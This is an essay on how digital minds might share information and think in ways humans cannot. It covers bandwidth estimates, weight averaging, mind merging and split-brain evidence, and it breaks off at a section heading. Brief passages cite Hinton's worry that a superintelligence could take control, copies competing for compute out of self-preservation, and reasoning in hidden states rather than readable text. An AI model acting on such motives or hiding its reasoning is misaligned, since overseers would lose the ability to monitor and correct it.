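# Qualitative Advantages of Digital Minds: Sharing Information and Thinking in Ways Humans Cannot

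## What the claim says, and the terms needed to judge it

A digital mind is a thinking system that runs as software. Sotala (2012) used the term in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* for both artificial intelligences and uploads, which are human minds moved onto a computer. The term applies whether or not the system is conscious. Sotala and others have argued that such minds would have advantages over humans that cannot be reduced to speed.

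The claim has three parts. Digital minds could share information in ways humans cannot, for instance by copying what one has learned directly into another. They could think in forms humans cannot, working through a problem in long lists of numbers instead of words or images. And they could gain further by combining these abilities with speed. The parts can hold or fail separately. Programs that pool everything they learn might still reason in ordinary sentences, and a program that reasons in numbers might run alone, with no others to share with.

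### Faster, more numerous, different in kind

A translator who works ten times faster than normal, following the same steps, translates a long contract in one hour instead of ten. The only advantage is speed, but it can matter a lot. Sotala points out that even a 10 per cent difference in speed gives the faster mind more than an extra month over a year.

Ten translators who split the contract also finish sooner. This advantage comes from having more workers, and a law firm can get it by hiring, though copying a program takes far less time than training a person.

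Now suppose one of the ten works out what an obscure term in the contract means, and a moment later the other nine know it too, without reading a note or hearing an explanation. This ability depends on how the minds are built and connected, so making the translators faster or adding more of them would not produce it. The term "qualitative advantage" covers abilities of this kind.

The line between a difference in speed and a difference in kind is blurry. Nine human translators could learn the meaning of the term from a short talk, and if direct copying only cut ten minutes to a second, it would be fair to call that an advantage in speed. The case for a difference in kind is stronger when the talk would last for years, or when nobody can put the knowledge into words, as with how to ride a bicycle. The judgment therefore depends largely on how much each way of communicating can convey.

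### The human side of the comparison

The usual figures for the brain's speed come from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs about two billion cycles a second. Axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, conduct at 120 metres a second or less, while light in an optical link travels at 300 million metres a second. Bostrom's list of digital advantages appears in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

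These numbers alone support only a claim about speed. But Bostrom also infers from the firing rate that anything the brain does in under a second can use little more than a hundred sequential steps, perhaps only a few dozen. The brain compensates by doing a great many things at once, but some calculations need long chains of steps in which each depends on the one before, and extra neurons do not shorten those chains.

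Working memory is the small store of items that a person can keep in mind while thinking. Bostrom puts it at four or five chunks. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* traces the estimate from Miller's seven, plus or minus two, to Cowan's later four, plus or minus one. A chunk is a group of items that already means something to the person. For example, *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* treats the twelve digits 911 007 101 123 as four chunks. The count also varies with the material. People recall around eight digits and close to six concrete words, but only one or two shaded cubes. When experimenters prevent silent rehearsal, the figure falls to about three chunks, according to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*. Because a chunk can contain a little information or a lot, nobody can convert this limit neatly into computer memory, and Bostrom calls a direct comparison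 misleading. He claims only that a mind with a larger store might grasp at a glance relationships that people have to work out piece by piece.

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) measured how fast speech carries information in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*. They recorded 170 native speakers of 17 languages reading 15 short texts aloud, and counted the syllables per second. From separate written material they estimated how many bits of information a syllable carries, which depends on how hard it is to predict from the syllable before it in the word. CNRS, the French national research centre, explains in its summary, *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019), that one bit corresponds to a choice between two possible syllables and five bits to a choice among 32. Basque syllables carry 4.8 bits each and Vietnamese syllables 8.0, but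 speakers talk faster in languages whose syllables carry less information. Multiplying syllables per second by bits per syllable gave an average of about 39 bits a second, which varies much less between languages than speaking speed does.

That figure may be too high, because a listener can use far more context than the previous syllable to predict what comes next. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to estimate how predictable each word in a real conversation is, given roughly the previous half-minute. They got about 13 bits a second, or four bits a word.

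*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an estimate by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister that people take in about a billion bits a second through their senses but put out only about ten through behaviour. The low figure counts only differences that matter to the task. In typing, an example from *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), it counts which key is pressed but not how hard. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept the low figure for deliberate thought but not for the whole brain, because they think the unconscious control of movement accounts for most of the information a person processes. The comparison with digital minds still largely holds, since what people tell each other has to pass through deliberate thought, which is slow.

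### How a language model works

Nearly all the experimental evidence on digital minds comes from language models, programs that continue a text by predicting what comes next. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, is a convenient example because its dimensions are public on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

The model handles text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary of 151,936. For each token in the input, it looks up a list of 4,096 numbers, which then passes through 36 layers. Each layer is a block of arithmetic that changes the list, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens, a step called attention. The list at any stage is called a hidden state. The weights are roughly eight billion numbers that contain everything the model has learned and determine how each layer changes the list. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while the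 model runs.

After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary and picks one. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. A hidden state might represent several plausible next steps, or uncertainty about which one is right. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) stresses that all of this information is discarded except the chosen token.

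One pass through the layers allows only a limited number of sequential steps. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* counts five per layer, which makes 470 for a much larger Qwen3 model with 94 layers. By the same count, Qwen3-8B has 180, not far from Bostrom's estimate of about a hundred for a second of brain activity. When a problem needs a longer chain of steps, the model has to write down an intermediate result and continue from there. This text is its chain of thought. It resembles a person thinking aloud, but *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that its real function is to carry the state of the calculation from one pass to the next.

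The last term is the KV cache. Each time the model produces a new token, attention uses information about every earlier one. To avoid recomputing this information, the software stores two sets of numbers for each token at each layer, called keys and values. The keys determine how relevant that token is to the current one, and the values hold the content that attention draws on.

An entry in this cache records more than its own token, because the model computed it using all the earlier text. In *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), Zhou, Zhou and colleagues gave models a set of facts followed by corrections, hid the cache entries for the outdated facts, and asked what had been true before the corrections. The models could still answer many of these questions. When the researchers also recomputed the later entries with the old facts hidden, accuracy on those questions fell by 20 to 41 percentage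 points, which shows that the later entries had kept some of the hidden information.

### Three channels and what they can hold

Information can pass from one model to another in three ways. The first model can write text, which people and any other model can read. It can share internal states (hidden states or a KV cache) without turning them into words. Or an engineer can copy or combine weights, so that the second model permanently acquires something the first one learned. Text and internal states affect only the current task, unless someone stores them or trains a model on them.

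A choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits, so a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. A list of numbers can carry at most as many bits as the computer uses to store it, usually 16 per number. For each token, Qwen3-8B's KV cache stores keys and values for each of the model's 36 layers. Each layer has eight sets of 128 numbers, called heads, for the keys and another eight for the values, which makes 73,728 numbers per token. The right-hand column below shows how long a person speaking at 39 bits a second would take to convey as many bits as each channel can hold.

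| Message | Calculation | Room in bits | Speaking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, vocabulary of 100,000 | log₂ 100,000 | about 17 | under half a second |
| One hidden state of 4,096 numbers | 4,096 × 16 | 65,536 | 28 minutes |
| KV cache of Qwen3-8B, per token | 8 × 128 × 36 × 2 × 16 | about 1.2 million | over 8 hours |
| A trillion weights | 1,000,000,000,000 × 16 | 16 trillion | about 13,000 years |

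Numbers like these are behind much of the interest in models that reason or communicate without words. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) compares about 15 bits for a token with 40,960 bits for a smaller hidden state of 2,560 numbers, a bandwidth gap of roughly 2,700 times. The scenario *AI 2027* makes the same comparison to argue that text is a bottleneck. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* quotes it and also gives the reply that tokens may divide up the space of hidden states along the lines that matter, and that the discarded detail may be superfluous.

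The arithmetic cannot settle that dispute, because capacity is only an upper limit. A blank hard disk can have enormous capacity while holding no information. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formulas. For n tokens from a vocabulary of size V, the capacity is n × log₂ V. For m vectors it is m × d × log₂ B, where d is the number of positions in the vector that vary independently and B is the number of values that a reader can tell apart at each position. Both d and B may be far smaller than the storage format suggests. The vector formula also assumes that every combination of values can occur. In practice, the amount of information that gets through also depends on how well one system encodes the message and the other uses it.

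Text also carries less information than it could. Bergey and DeDeo's figure of four bits a word is well below the 17 bits a single token could carry, because most words are partly predictable from what came before.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how far vectors fall short of their theoretical capacity. For each text, they searched for one input vector that would make a fixed model, Llama-3.1-8B, reproduce it. With the best vectors, the model reproduced passages of 1,568 tokens almost perfectly. The model could predict much of an ordinary book without help, so the vector had to supply only the rest, about 4,900 bits. That is some 7 per cent of the theoretical limit for a vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers. For strings of random words, the longest passage fell to 792 tokens, but the information supplied stayed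 nearly the same, at around 4,500 bits. The limit therefore depended on how much the model could not predict, rather than on the length of the text. Finding these vectors also took a separate search for every passage. Ordinary encoders, which convert a text without any search, typically encode no more than about ten tokens per vector without loss.

The KV cache's 1.2 million bits per token overstate the information it carries for a different reason. Once the weights are fixed, the text completely determines the cache. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form at most 100,000¹⁰ different texts, and so can produce at most that many different caches. Identifying one of them takes about 166 bits, though the cache occupies twelve million. An exact copy of the model with the same text could compute the whole cache, so receiving it saves computation but adds no information. A cache offers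 more when the alternative is a short written summary that omits most of the text, or when the sending model has different weights and its states reflect knowledge that the receiving model lacks. In the second case, the receiving model may be unable to use the cache, as Khare (2026) found in *Think Before You Speak* for most of the model pairs he tried.

Weights also hold less than their format allows. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 bits to 32 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so the models used very little of the added capacity. The largest model in the study had 1.5 billion weights, so extrapolating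 to a trillion is uncertain. If the rate did hold, a trillion 16-bit weights would store 3.6 trillion bits instead of 16 trillion, and a person would need about 2,900 years to speak those 3.6 trillion bits.

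## Early proposals: lists of digital advantages and minds that merge

Sotala sorted the possible advantages of digital minds into four groups: better hardware than a brain, the ability to improve themselves, better co-operation with other minds, and human handicaps, such as biased reasoning, that they might not share. Bostrom published a similar list two years later. Most entries on both lists concern speed or numbers, but a few would be differences in kind, such as copying knowledge from mind to mind or designing new mental faculties. In a companion paper, Sotala and the computer scientist Harri Valpola considered merging two minds into one.

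### The two lists

The simplest advantages come from hardware, since a digital mind, unlike a human one, can move to a bigger computer. More processors do not always mean faster thought, however. Under Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites, n processors that can share a fraction f of a job finish it 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast as one processor would. A thousand processors that share 90 per cent of the work are therefore only about ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth still has to run step by step. Sotala suggests that extra processors might instead act like a larger working memory, letting the mind follow more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations in a decision.

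A mind with access to its own program could also replace its methods with better ones. Sotala gives the example of a standard production-planning problem, on which computer performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

People who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. For example, when asked how much a company will grow in five years, they may extend its past growth. People may also have evolved to hold beliefs that win them allies, whether or not the beliefs are true. Sotala thinks a digital mind could edit out these human handicaps or never have them.

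He notes that some advantages on the list, above all copying, require plenty of hardware, and that nearly all the others require minds that someone can understand well enough to modify. If intelligence turns out to be a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, improving a mind could be slow and difficult. This objection applies less to copying, since anyone can copy a file without knowing how its contents work.

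Sotala also considers an objection from Bach, who argued in 2010 that companies, churches and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual. On that view, artificial intelligence would give organisations more of the same kind of power. Sotala replies that organisations become less efficient as they grow, and that they can add people but cannot make them think faster, design new mental modules for them or copy a skill from one person to another.

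*Superintelligence 5*, the notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises the three ways he thinks a mind could far surpass humans. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is best at jobs that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, even if it has no great advantage at the work they can do. Bostrom compares the gap between it and humans to the gap between humans and other animals. He also thinks that each form could eventually create the other two, so all three could eventually solve the same problems, though not equally soon or directly. Whether an advantage in quality is ultimately only an advantage in speed is a separate dispute.

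Bostrom's list, as AI Impacts reprints it, contains ten advantages, five of hardware and five of software. Most have a counterpart in Sotala's paper.

| Bostrom's entry | What it means | Closest entry in Sotala |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of elements | Processors switch faster than neurons | Serial power |
| Internal communication speed | Signals cross the system faster | None |
| Number of elements | Computers can outgrow a skull | Parallel power |
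| Storage capacity | Larger working and long-term memory | Increased memory |
| Reliability, lifespan, sensors | Less noise, no fatigue or ageing, more inputs | Partly, freedom from fatigue |
| Editability | Easy experiments on the mind itself | Self-modification |
| Duplicability | Fast, exact copies | Copyability |
| Goal coordination | Copies that want the same thing | Perfect co-operation |
| Memory sharing | Swapping what each has learned | Transfer of skills |
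| New modules, modalities and algorithms | Built-in talent for new subjects | New mental modules, better algorithms |

Internal communication speed, which Sotala does not list, limits how large a single mind can be. If any two parts of a mind must exchange a signal and a reply within ten milliseconds, they can be at most 60 centimetres apart when signals travel at 120 metres a second, and 1,500 kilometres apart when signals travel at the speed of light. This is why Bostrom compares the largest such computer to a dwarf planet.

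In a 2013 post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher gave the name "Decisive Advantage Thesis" to the claim that artificial intelligences would have decisive advantages over humans. Two larger arguments rely on this thesis. One is I. J. Good's argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". The other is that a machine with hostile goals and vastly more power than humanity would probably bring disaster. Danaher found Sotala's case for the thesis reasonably strong but thought that supporters of both arguments would also have to show that the advantages are of the right kind. For example, a mind that can swap skills with its copies is not necessarily better at designing smarter minds.

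### Copying minds, skills and memories

A copy of a digital mind could start productive work as soon as a computer was free to run it, whereas people usually need two or three decades before they can do so. Bostrom adds that a copy has all the original's knowledge, while a child is born with none of what its parents learned.

Copying alone only adds more minds, and one reader of *Superintelligence 5* doubted that this would achieve much. The reader estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, and attributed the fall to scientists' inability to absorb most of what their colleagues discover. Other readers thought the remaining problems were harder because earlier scientists had solved the easy ones. Digital minds that shared knowledge directly would avoid the slowdown if it comes from the difficulty of absorbing other people's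 results, but sharing would help much less if the problems themselves have become harder.

Bostrom suggests that a billion copies of a program could synchronise their databases at intervals, after which every copy would know whatever any of them had learned in the previous hour. He adds, "Direct memory transfer requires standardized representational formats." Two machine minds of different designs could not easily exchange complex thoughts, and neither could the first generation of brain emulations. Each brain stores what it knows in its own format, probably in patterns across very many neurons, and an emulation would inherit that format.

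Sotala suggests that digital minds could transfer skills, provided that the skills come in separable pieces. A mind that had mastered a skill could then package it as a module and give it to all the others. In the extreme case, a population might keep nearly all its skills in a few shared modules, and each member would learn very little for itself.

Both proposals are easiest to picture for a program that keeps its knowledge in files, as a database does. In a neural network, the same weights serve many purposes. If one copy of a network learns chess and another learns Portuguese, training may change many of the same weights in both. Overwriting the second copy's weights with the first's would then give it chess but erase its Portuguese. The copies have the same format, as Bostrom requires, but combining what they learned takes another method, and researchers have since tested several.

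Copies might also understand each other better in ordinary language. Sotala treats words as symbols that each listener maps onto a private system of concepts, and people misunderstand each other when their mappings differ. Copies would start with almost identical concepts. He also imagines a module that would check a message against the many ways different listeners might interpret it, then add caveats to rule out the wrong readings. Both ideas would work with plain text, without a new channel between minds.

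### A sense for code

People see without effort, although turning the two-dimensional patterns on their retinas into a three-dimensional scene takes an enormous amount of computation. They find school geometry much harder. Bostrom argues that this is because the brain has dedicated machinery for vision but must use general-purpose thought for geometry. A digital mind might have equally specialised machinery for engineering, programming or business strategy.

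Sotala takes his main example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, who proposed a "codic cortex" that would perceive computer code as the visual cortex perceives objects. The visual cortex picks out what stays constant while other things change. A blue object still looks blue under yellow light, for instance, although it sends different wavelengths to the eye. A codic cortex would similarly pick out what stays constant across differently written programs. For example, two programs might calculate the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, one with a loop and the other by repeatedly calling itself. A human programmer has to work out that they do the same thing, whereas a mind with a codic cortex would see it at once.

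A codic cortex could not be infallible, because mathematicians have proved that no method can decide, for every possible pair of programs, whether the two always give the same results. It would need shortcuts that work on the code people actually write, much as vision relies on regularities in ordinary scenes and fails on optical illusions. This fits Sotala's general argument that a specialised module is efficient because it exploits the regularities of its subject.

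The example also leaves unclear how deep the difference goes, since a programmer can establish in a few minutes that the two Fibonacci programs give the same results. The codic cortex would do more than save time only if seeing such things at a glance let a mind grasp a whole large program at once and notice relationships that nobody would have thought to check.

### Copies with the same goals

Human groups often fail to achieve what all their members want. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 that when everyone benefits from a result and one person's contribution makes almost no difference, each member has a reason to let the others do the work. Sotala suggests that copies of a mind might have no self-interest, in which case they would have no reason to hold back and no need to police each other. Bostrom calls a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal a "copy clan"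 and expects it to avoid such problems.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described how emulated people might form superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Such a group could save the state of a rested, highly motivated emulation, run a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this could multiply output several times on tasks that take less than about an hour. The group could also try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, use the most successful copies as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest.

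The same method would keep the copies' goals from drifting. Different experiences might gradually give copies different values, so the superorganism would thoroughly test the saved version's loyalties and replace each working copy before it had time to change. Shulman imagines states using such copies as soldiers or police, for good or bad purposes. Two rival states could also monitor a treaty through joint teams of copies from both sides.

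Some people already hold views that could lead an emulation to accept its own deletion. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. An emulation that believed the person survives might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion as soldiers accept the risk of death for their country. Shulman also expects competition to favour emulations that are willing to be deleted. If copying drives wages down to the cost of running a computer, even a modest advantage in productivity could let superorganisms outbid everyone else.

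The economist Robin Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He argued that groups whose members have identical values can still co-ordinate poorly, because groups also fail to co-ordinate for other reasons. He added that ordinary property rights and contracts could achieve most of the gains Shulman describes, especially since an emulation could agree to the terms of a copy's life before creating it. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that shared values help only if they are the right ones. For example, two copies with identical characters would compete for the last free computer if each cared most about its own survival.

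Danaher also doubted that machines would co-operate perfectly, because some capacity for self-interest might be a "good trick" that any highly intelligent machine would acquire. Even ant colonies, the usual comparison, do not co-operate perfectly.

Hanson's most damaging point is that copies adapt to the different jobs they do, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind that has all their adaptations. A superorganism that keeps returning to a single saved state would lose those adaptations and innovate less. Shulman allows for new snapshots during longer jobs, once a copy has learned what the job requires, but a new snapshot also preserves any change in the copy's values. The memory sharing Bostrom describes has the same problem, since copies that exchange everything they have learned might also exchange changes in their goals.

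### Joining two brains

Memory sharing leaves each mind separate, but *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) considered how minds might merge. Sotala and Valpola expected that two brains, if linked directly as the parts of each brain already are, would begin communicating as if they belonged to one brain. In a complete merger, anything one mind could consciously recall would become available to the other.

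They illustrate the benefit with an economist and a physicist. Some phenomenon in economics might resemble one in physics so closely that the comparison would solve a problem, but only someone with deep knowledge of both subjects would notice. The two could explain their fields to each other at length, but neither knows in advance which parts the other needs. If their minds merged, the relevant physics could come to mind while the economist was thinking about economics, just as his own memories do. The benefit would go beyond faster communication, because he could use knowledge he would never have thought to ask for.

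The links would be easiest to make between emulations. If one computer ran the brains of two people, Albert and Bob, a programmer could connect a neuron in Albert's brain to one in Bob's much as they would connect two of Albert's own. In living people the links would have to be physical. The corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain, contains 200 to 250 million fibres. Sotala and Valpola guess that a merger would need at least millions of links, while a leading experimental implant in 2012 had 96 electrodes.

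At first, signals from Bob's neurons would mean nothing to Albert's brain, which has never received them and would have to learn from experience what they predict. Sotala and Valpola use a theory of attention called biased competition to explain how the links could work. Each area of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has its own main source of input, which often fits more than one interpretation. Signals from neighbouring areas favour one interpretation over the others, and the areas settle on the same object. Two brains with enough links could influence each other in the same way until both were attending to one thing.

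The proposal therefore depends heavily on the cortex's ability to adapt. Sotala and Valpola cite experiments in which surgeons rerouted signals from young animals' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, which then developed responses to visual signals. Mice given a gene for an extra light-sensitive pigment learned to distinguish colours that ordinary mice cannot. Adults who receive images as patterns of stimulation on the tongue eventually report something like seeing. Sotala and Valpola infer that most of the cortex runs variations of one general method, which could also learn to use signals from another brain. The evidence from adults is weaker than that from young animals, and they acknowledge that mature areas lose much of their flexibility.

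For living people, Sotala and Valpola prefer an indirect route through an artificial extension of the cortex, which they call an exocortex. The brain would take months or years to adapt to it and might gradually move memories and functions into it. Two people could then connect their exocortices. If these had a standard interface, each person would need to learn it only once and could use it with strangers, as people do with a language. An exocortex might also support several conscious trains of thought at once. Sotala and Valpola think a biological brain cannot do this because the neural activity behind each one would interfere with the others. Software could play the same role between emulations.

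Bostrom was sceptical of implants as a way to improve healthy minds. In a passage that a reader quotes under *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, he points out that the retina already sends nearly ten million bits a second into the brain. More data would not make a person think or learn much faster unless the machinery that interprets it, which includes almost the whole brain, also improved. This objection is strong against a device that only adds input but weaker against an exocortex that does some of the interpreting, though building one would mean reproducing much of what the cortex does. Another reader expected larger gains from a device that read thoughts directly, since the brain's output is slower than its input.

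Bostrom's view of brain emulations is closer to Sotala and Valpola's than it seems. Bostrom denies that the first emulations could easily swap memories as files. Sotala and Valpola agree that brains need time to learn each other's signals, and propose either a long period of adjustment or a standard format that both sides learn. If they are right, emulation would solve the problem of making millions of connections between brains, but the brains would still have to learn to interpret the signals.

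Sotala and Valpola give the name Albob to the person created by merging Albert and Bob. Albob would remember both lives and might well feel like both men. Some philosophers would say that both had survived, because Albob's memories and character continue theirs. Others hold that a person can survive only as the sole continuation of an earlier one, and would count Albob as a new person. Zohny and Savulescu (2024), in *When Two Become One*, think the pace of a merger matters. A sudden merger could break so many links with each person's former memories and intentions that it amounted to a kind of death, while a gradual one might let both identities continue.

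Many people would refuse to merge because they wanted privacy or did not trust the other mind. An enemy could even build a flawed mind and send it to join a group and damage the group from within. Two minds might also discover too late that their goals differ. Sotala and Valpola imagine two communists who merge and then find that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Even so, they expect selection to favour minds that care little about remaining separate, if merging makes minds more productive and productive minds can afford more copies of themselves. They compare the result to bacteria, which take up useful genes from one another without keeping a fixed genetic identity. In the most extreme case, minds would share nearly all knowledge and differ mainly in their goals.

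### Split-brain patients and joined twins

To control severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes separate the two halves of the brain by cutting the corpus callosum. Sotala and Valpola take this operation to produce two conscious minds, and they describe merging two brains, which nobody has done, as the same operation in reverse.

In one well-known test, an experimenter shows a patient the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The left half of the brain, which usually controls speech, receives only the word on the right, so the patient reports seeing "dog". When the patient is asked to draw what appeared, the left hand, which the right half controls, draws a fire, so neither half combines the words into "hot dog". Zohny and Savulescu describe a boy whom researchers asked what he wanted to be. One half of his brain chose racing driver, and the other chose draftsman.

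In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) studied how much of the connection between its halves a brain needs. They compared three patients whose surgeons had cut the whole callosum with a fourth, BT, who still had about a centimetre of it at the back. They asked the patients to count fingers at the edge of their vision, show on one hand where someone had touched the other, name objects they could feel but not see, copy patterns with coloured blocks, and make gestures on command. Patients showed disconnection if they succeeded when one half of the brain could do the whole task but failed when information had to cross between the halves.

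The three patients with complete cuts showed disconnection. BT showed none on any of the tests, although the researchers had expected his remaining fibres to carry only visual information. They suggest that his brain had reorganised itself to send other kinds of information through the same narrow strip. That supports Sotala and Valpola's claim that the cortex can learn to use whatever connection it has.

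This evidence still comes from only one patient. BT had also had longer to recover, since the researchers first tested him 70 months after surgery and tested the others after 6 to 34 months. The tasks required little information to cross between the halves of his brain. Reporting a number of fingers from one to five takes just over two bits, far less than a physicist's understanding of a theory. Even the remaining strip may contain millions of fibres, so the case does not show that a merger could work with fewer. The two halves of BT's brain had also developed together with a full callosum for 22 years before the operation, a shared history that Albert's and Bob's brains would lack.

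Researchers also disagree about whether the operation creates two minds. *Split-Brain*, a review by researchers from opposing sides of the debate, reports that it disrupts functions from perception to attention but leaves others, such as control of action, apparently unified. It concludes that the evidence cannot yet show whether consciousness divides, and that the answer may be somewhere between one mind and two. *Visual integration across fixation* (Pinto, Villa and colleagues, 2023) argues that automatic processing splits while conscious processing stays whole. If this is right, cutting the callosum does not turn one conscious mind into two, and split-brain cases give little reason to expect that connecting two brains would turn two minds into one, though they would still show that the fibres matter for sharing information.

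Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins joined at the head, come closer to the proposal because they are two people. A thin band of tissue connects their brains at the thalamus, which relays signals to the rest of the brain. According to Zohny and Savulescu, each twin can report what the other's eyes see and locate a touch on the other's body. Krista reacts when Tatiana eats something Krista dislikes. Each can also move some of the other's limbs, and the twins say they can talk to each other silently.

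These accounts vary in quality. The Week's *A bond like no other* describes Krista taking a drink and Tatiana, who was not looking at her, putting a hand to her chest and saying "Whoa". The article acknowledges that in other twins this would be an interesting coincidence. Zohny and Savulescu know of no experiment that has tested the silent conversations. If the reports are accurate, two people can share sensations and some control of movement through a natural link and still think of themselves as separate. The reports do not show whether one twin could use complicated knowledge that only the other had learned. The twins' brains also grew with the link, so neither had to adapt to a stranger's signals in adulthood.

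Artificial links between people are much cruder. In BrainNet, a 2019 experiment that Zohny and Savulescu describe, two people watched a game like Tetris and decided whether to rotate a block. A computer detected their decisions from electrical activity at the scalp. It then sent the decisions to a third person, who could not see the screen, through magnetic pulses over the visual part of that person's brain. The third person acted on an instruction that a single spoken word could have conveyed.

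### Predictions for later systems

Researchers can test several of these ideas on artificial neural networks, without surgery. Bostrom's condition on formats implies that exact copies of a network should be able to use each other's internal states immediately, while separately trained networks should fail until someone builds a translator or trains them together. Khare failed with most of the model pairs he tried, which fits this prediction. If unrelated networks could often use each other's states without a translator or joint training, that would count against Bostrom and suggest that different minds develop similar formats on their own.

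The prediction about synchronising requires more than copying a finished model. Two copies would have to learn different skills and then combine them so that each copy had both. To be more than a convenience, the exchange should also take much less computation than training each copy on everything the other had studied.

To test whether copies share goals, researchers would need to check whether the copies still want the same things after different experiences, and whether they co-operate when they want something only one of them can have. The hardest case for Bostrom's and Shulman's hopes is when copies synchronise after their values have diverged. If a copy whose values have changed passes on a useful skill, the others may acquire its new values too. Sotala and Valpola list it as an open question whether anyone could transfer the skill without the values.

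## Copies that pool what they learn through their weights

Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program that all know whatever any one of them has learned. Developers already train large models in a way that comes close to this. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, treats it as a main reason to expect digital minds to overtake human ones. The training method works because the copies stay nearly identical while they learn. Copies that learn separately for longer, as workers in different jobs would, are much harder to combine.

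### Hinton's argument

A digital computer follows its instructions exactly, so the same model gives the same results on any suitable machine. This takes precisely made chips and a lot of energy, but it lets the model outlive its hardware. Hinton calls such a model immortal because an engineer can load its weights onto another machine.

Hinton contrasts it with "mortal" computation, in which a machine learns to use the quirks of its own components. Such a machine could run on very little power, as a brain does, but what it learned would suit only those components and would be lost when they failed. Before then, a younger machine could learn from it by imitating its outputs, which Hinton calls a slow and painful process. Likewise, a human teacher cannot copy the strengths of her brain's connections into a student's brain, so she has to speak, at about 39 bits a second, and the student's brain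 has to find its own way to produce similar answers.

Thousands of identical digital agents can each study a different dataset, then average the resulting changes in their weights. According to Hinton, this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person. He adds that digital computers can use backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight should change, and that no method yet found for analogue hardware scales nearly as well.

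Hinton concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge and may soon be much more intelligent than people. He expects digital minds to be less prone to religion and war because they are immortal and did not evolve. But he thinks people probably could not stop a digital superintelligence that wanted to take control, so the most urgent task, in his view, is to learn how to ensure that none ever wants to. His argument about learning is separate from these views about motives and depends on whether averaging weight changes pools knowledge.

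### Why synchronised copies learn as one

Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how wrong a model's predictions are. The gradient shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and each training step moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose M copies have the same weights θ, and copy m has loss Lₘ(θ) on its own data. Their average loss is L(θ) = (1/M) Σ Lₘ(θ). Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients,

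∇L(θ) = (1/M) Σ ∇Lₘ(θ).

The average of the copies' gradients is therefore exactly the gradient that a single learner would compute from all their data. If every copy takes the same step using that average, the copies stay identical and end up with the same weights as the single learner would.

A model with one weight, w, is a simple example. Both copies start at w = 0. Copy A's loss is (w − 2)² and copy B's is (w − 6)², so their gradients are −4 and −12, which average −8. A single model trained on both datasets would have the loss ½[(w − 2)² + (w − 6)²], whose gradient, 2w − 8, is also −8 at the start. If the copies both apply the average gradient with a step size of 0.1, they move to 0.8, as does the single model. Further steps bring all three towards 4, the value with the lowest average loss. A large model has billions of weights, so it can often fit both datasets well instead of ending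 up midway between them.

The same procedure works across several data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how each site would process a share of the data proportional to its computing capacity and exchange gradients with the others. Every site would then update its copy of the weights with the combined gradients.

With a thousand copies, each one processes a thousandth of the data but ends up with weights that reflect all of it. People who divide a library among themselves each know only the books they read and what the others manage to explain. This is an advantage for digital minds, but it has limits. The copies learn no more than one learner would from the same data in equally large batches, and they take one step based on a thousand times more data rather than a thousand separate steps. Since they differ only while computing a gradient,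 they are more accurately described as a single learner than as a thousand minds sharing knowledge.

### Synchronising less often

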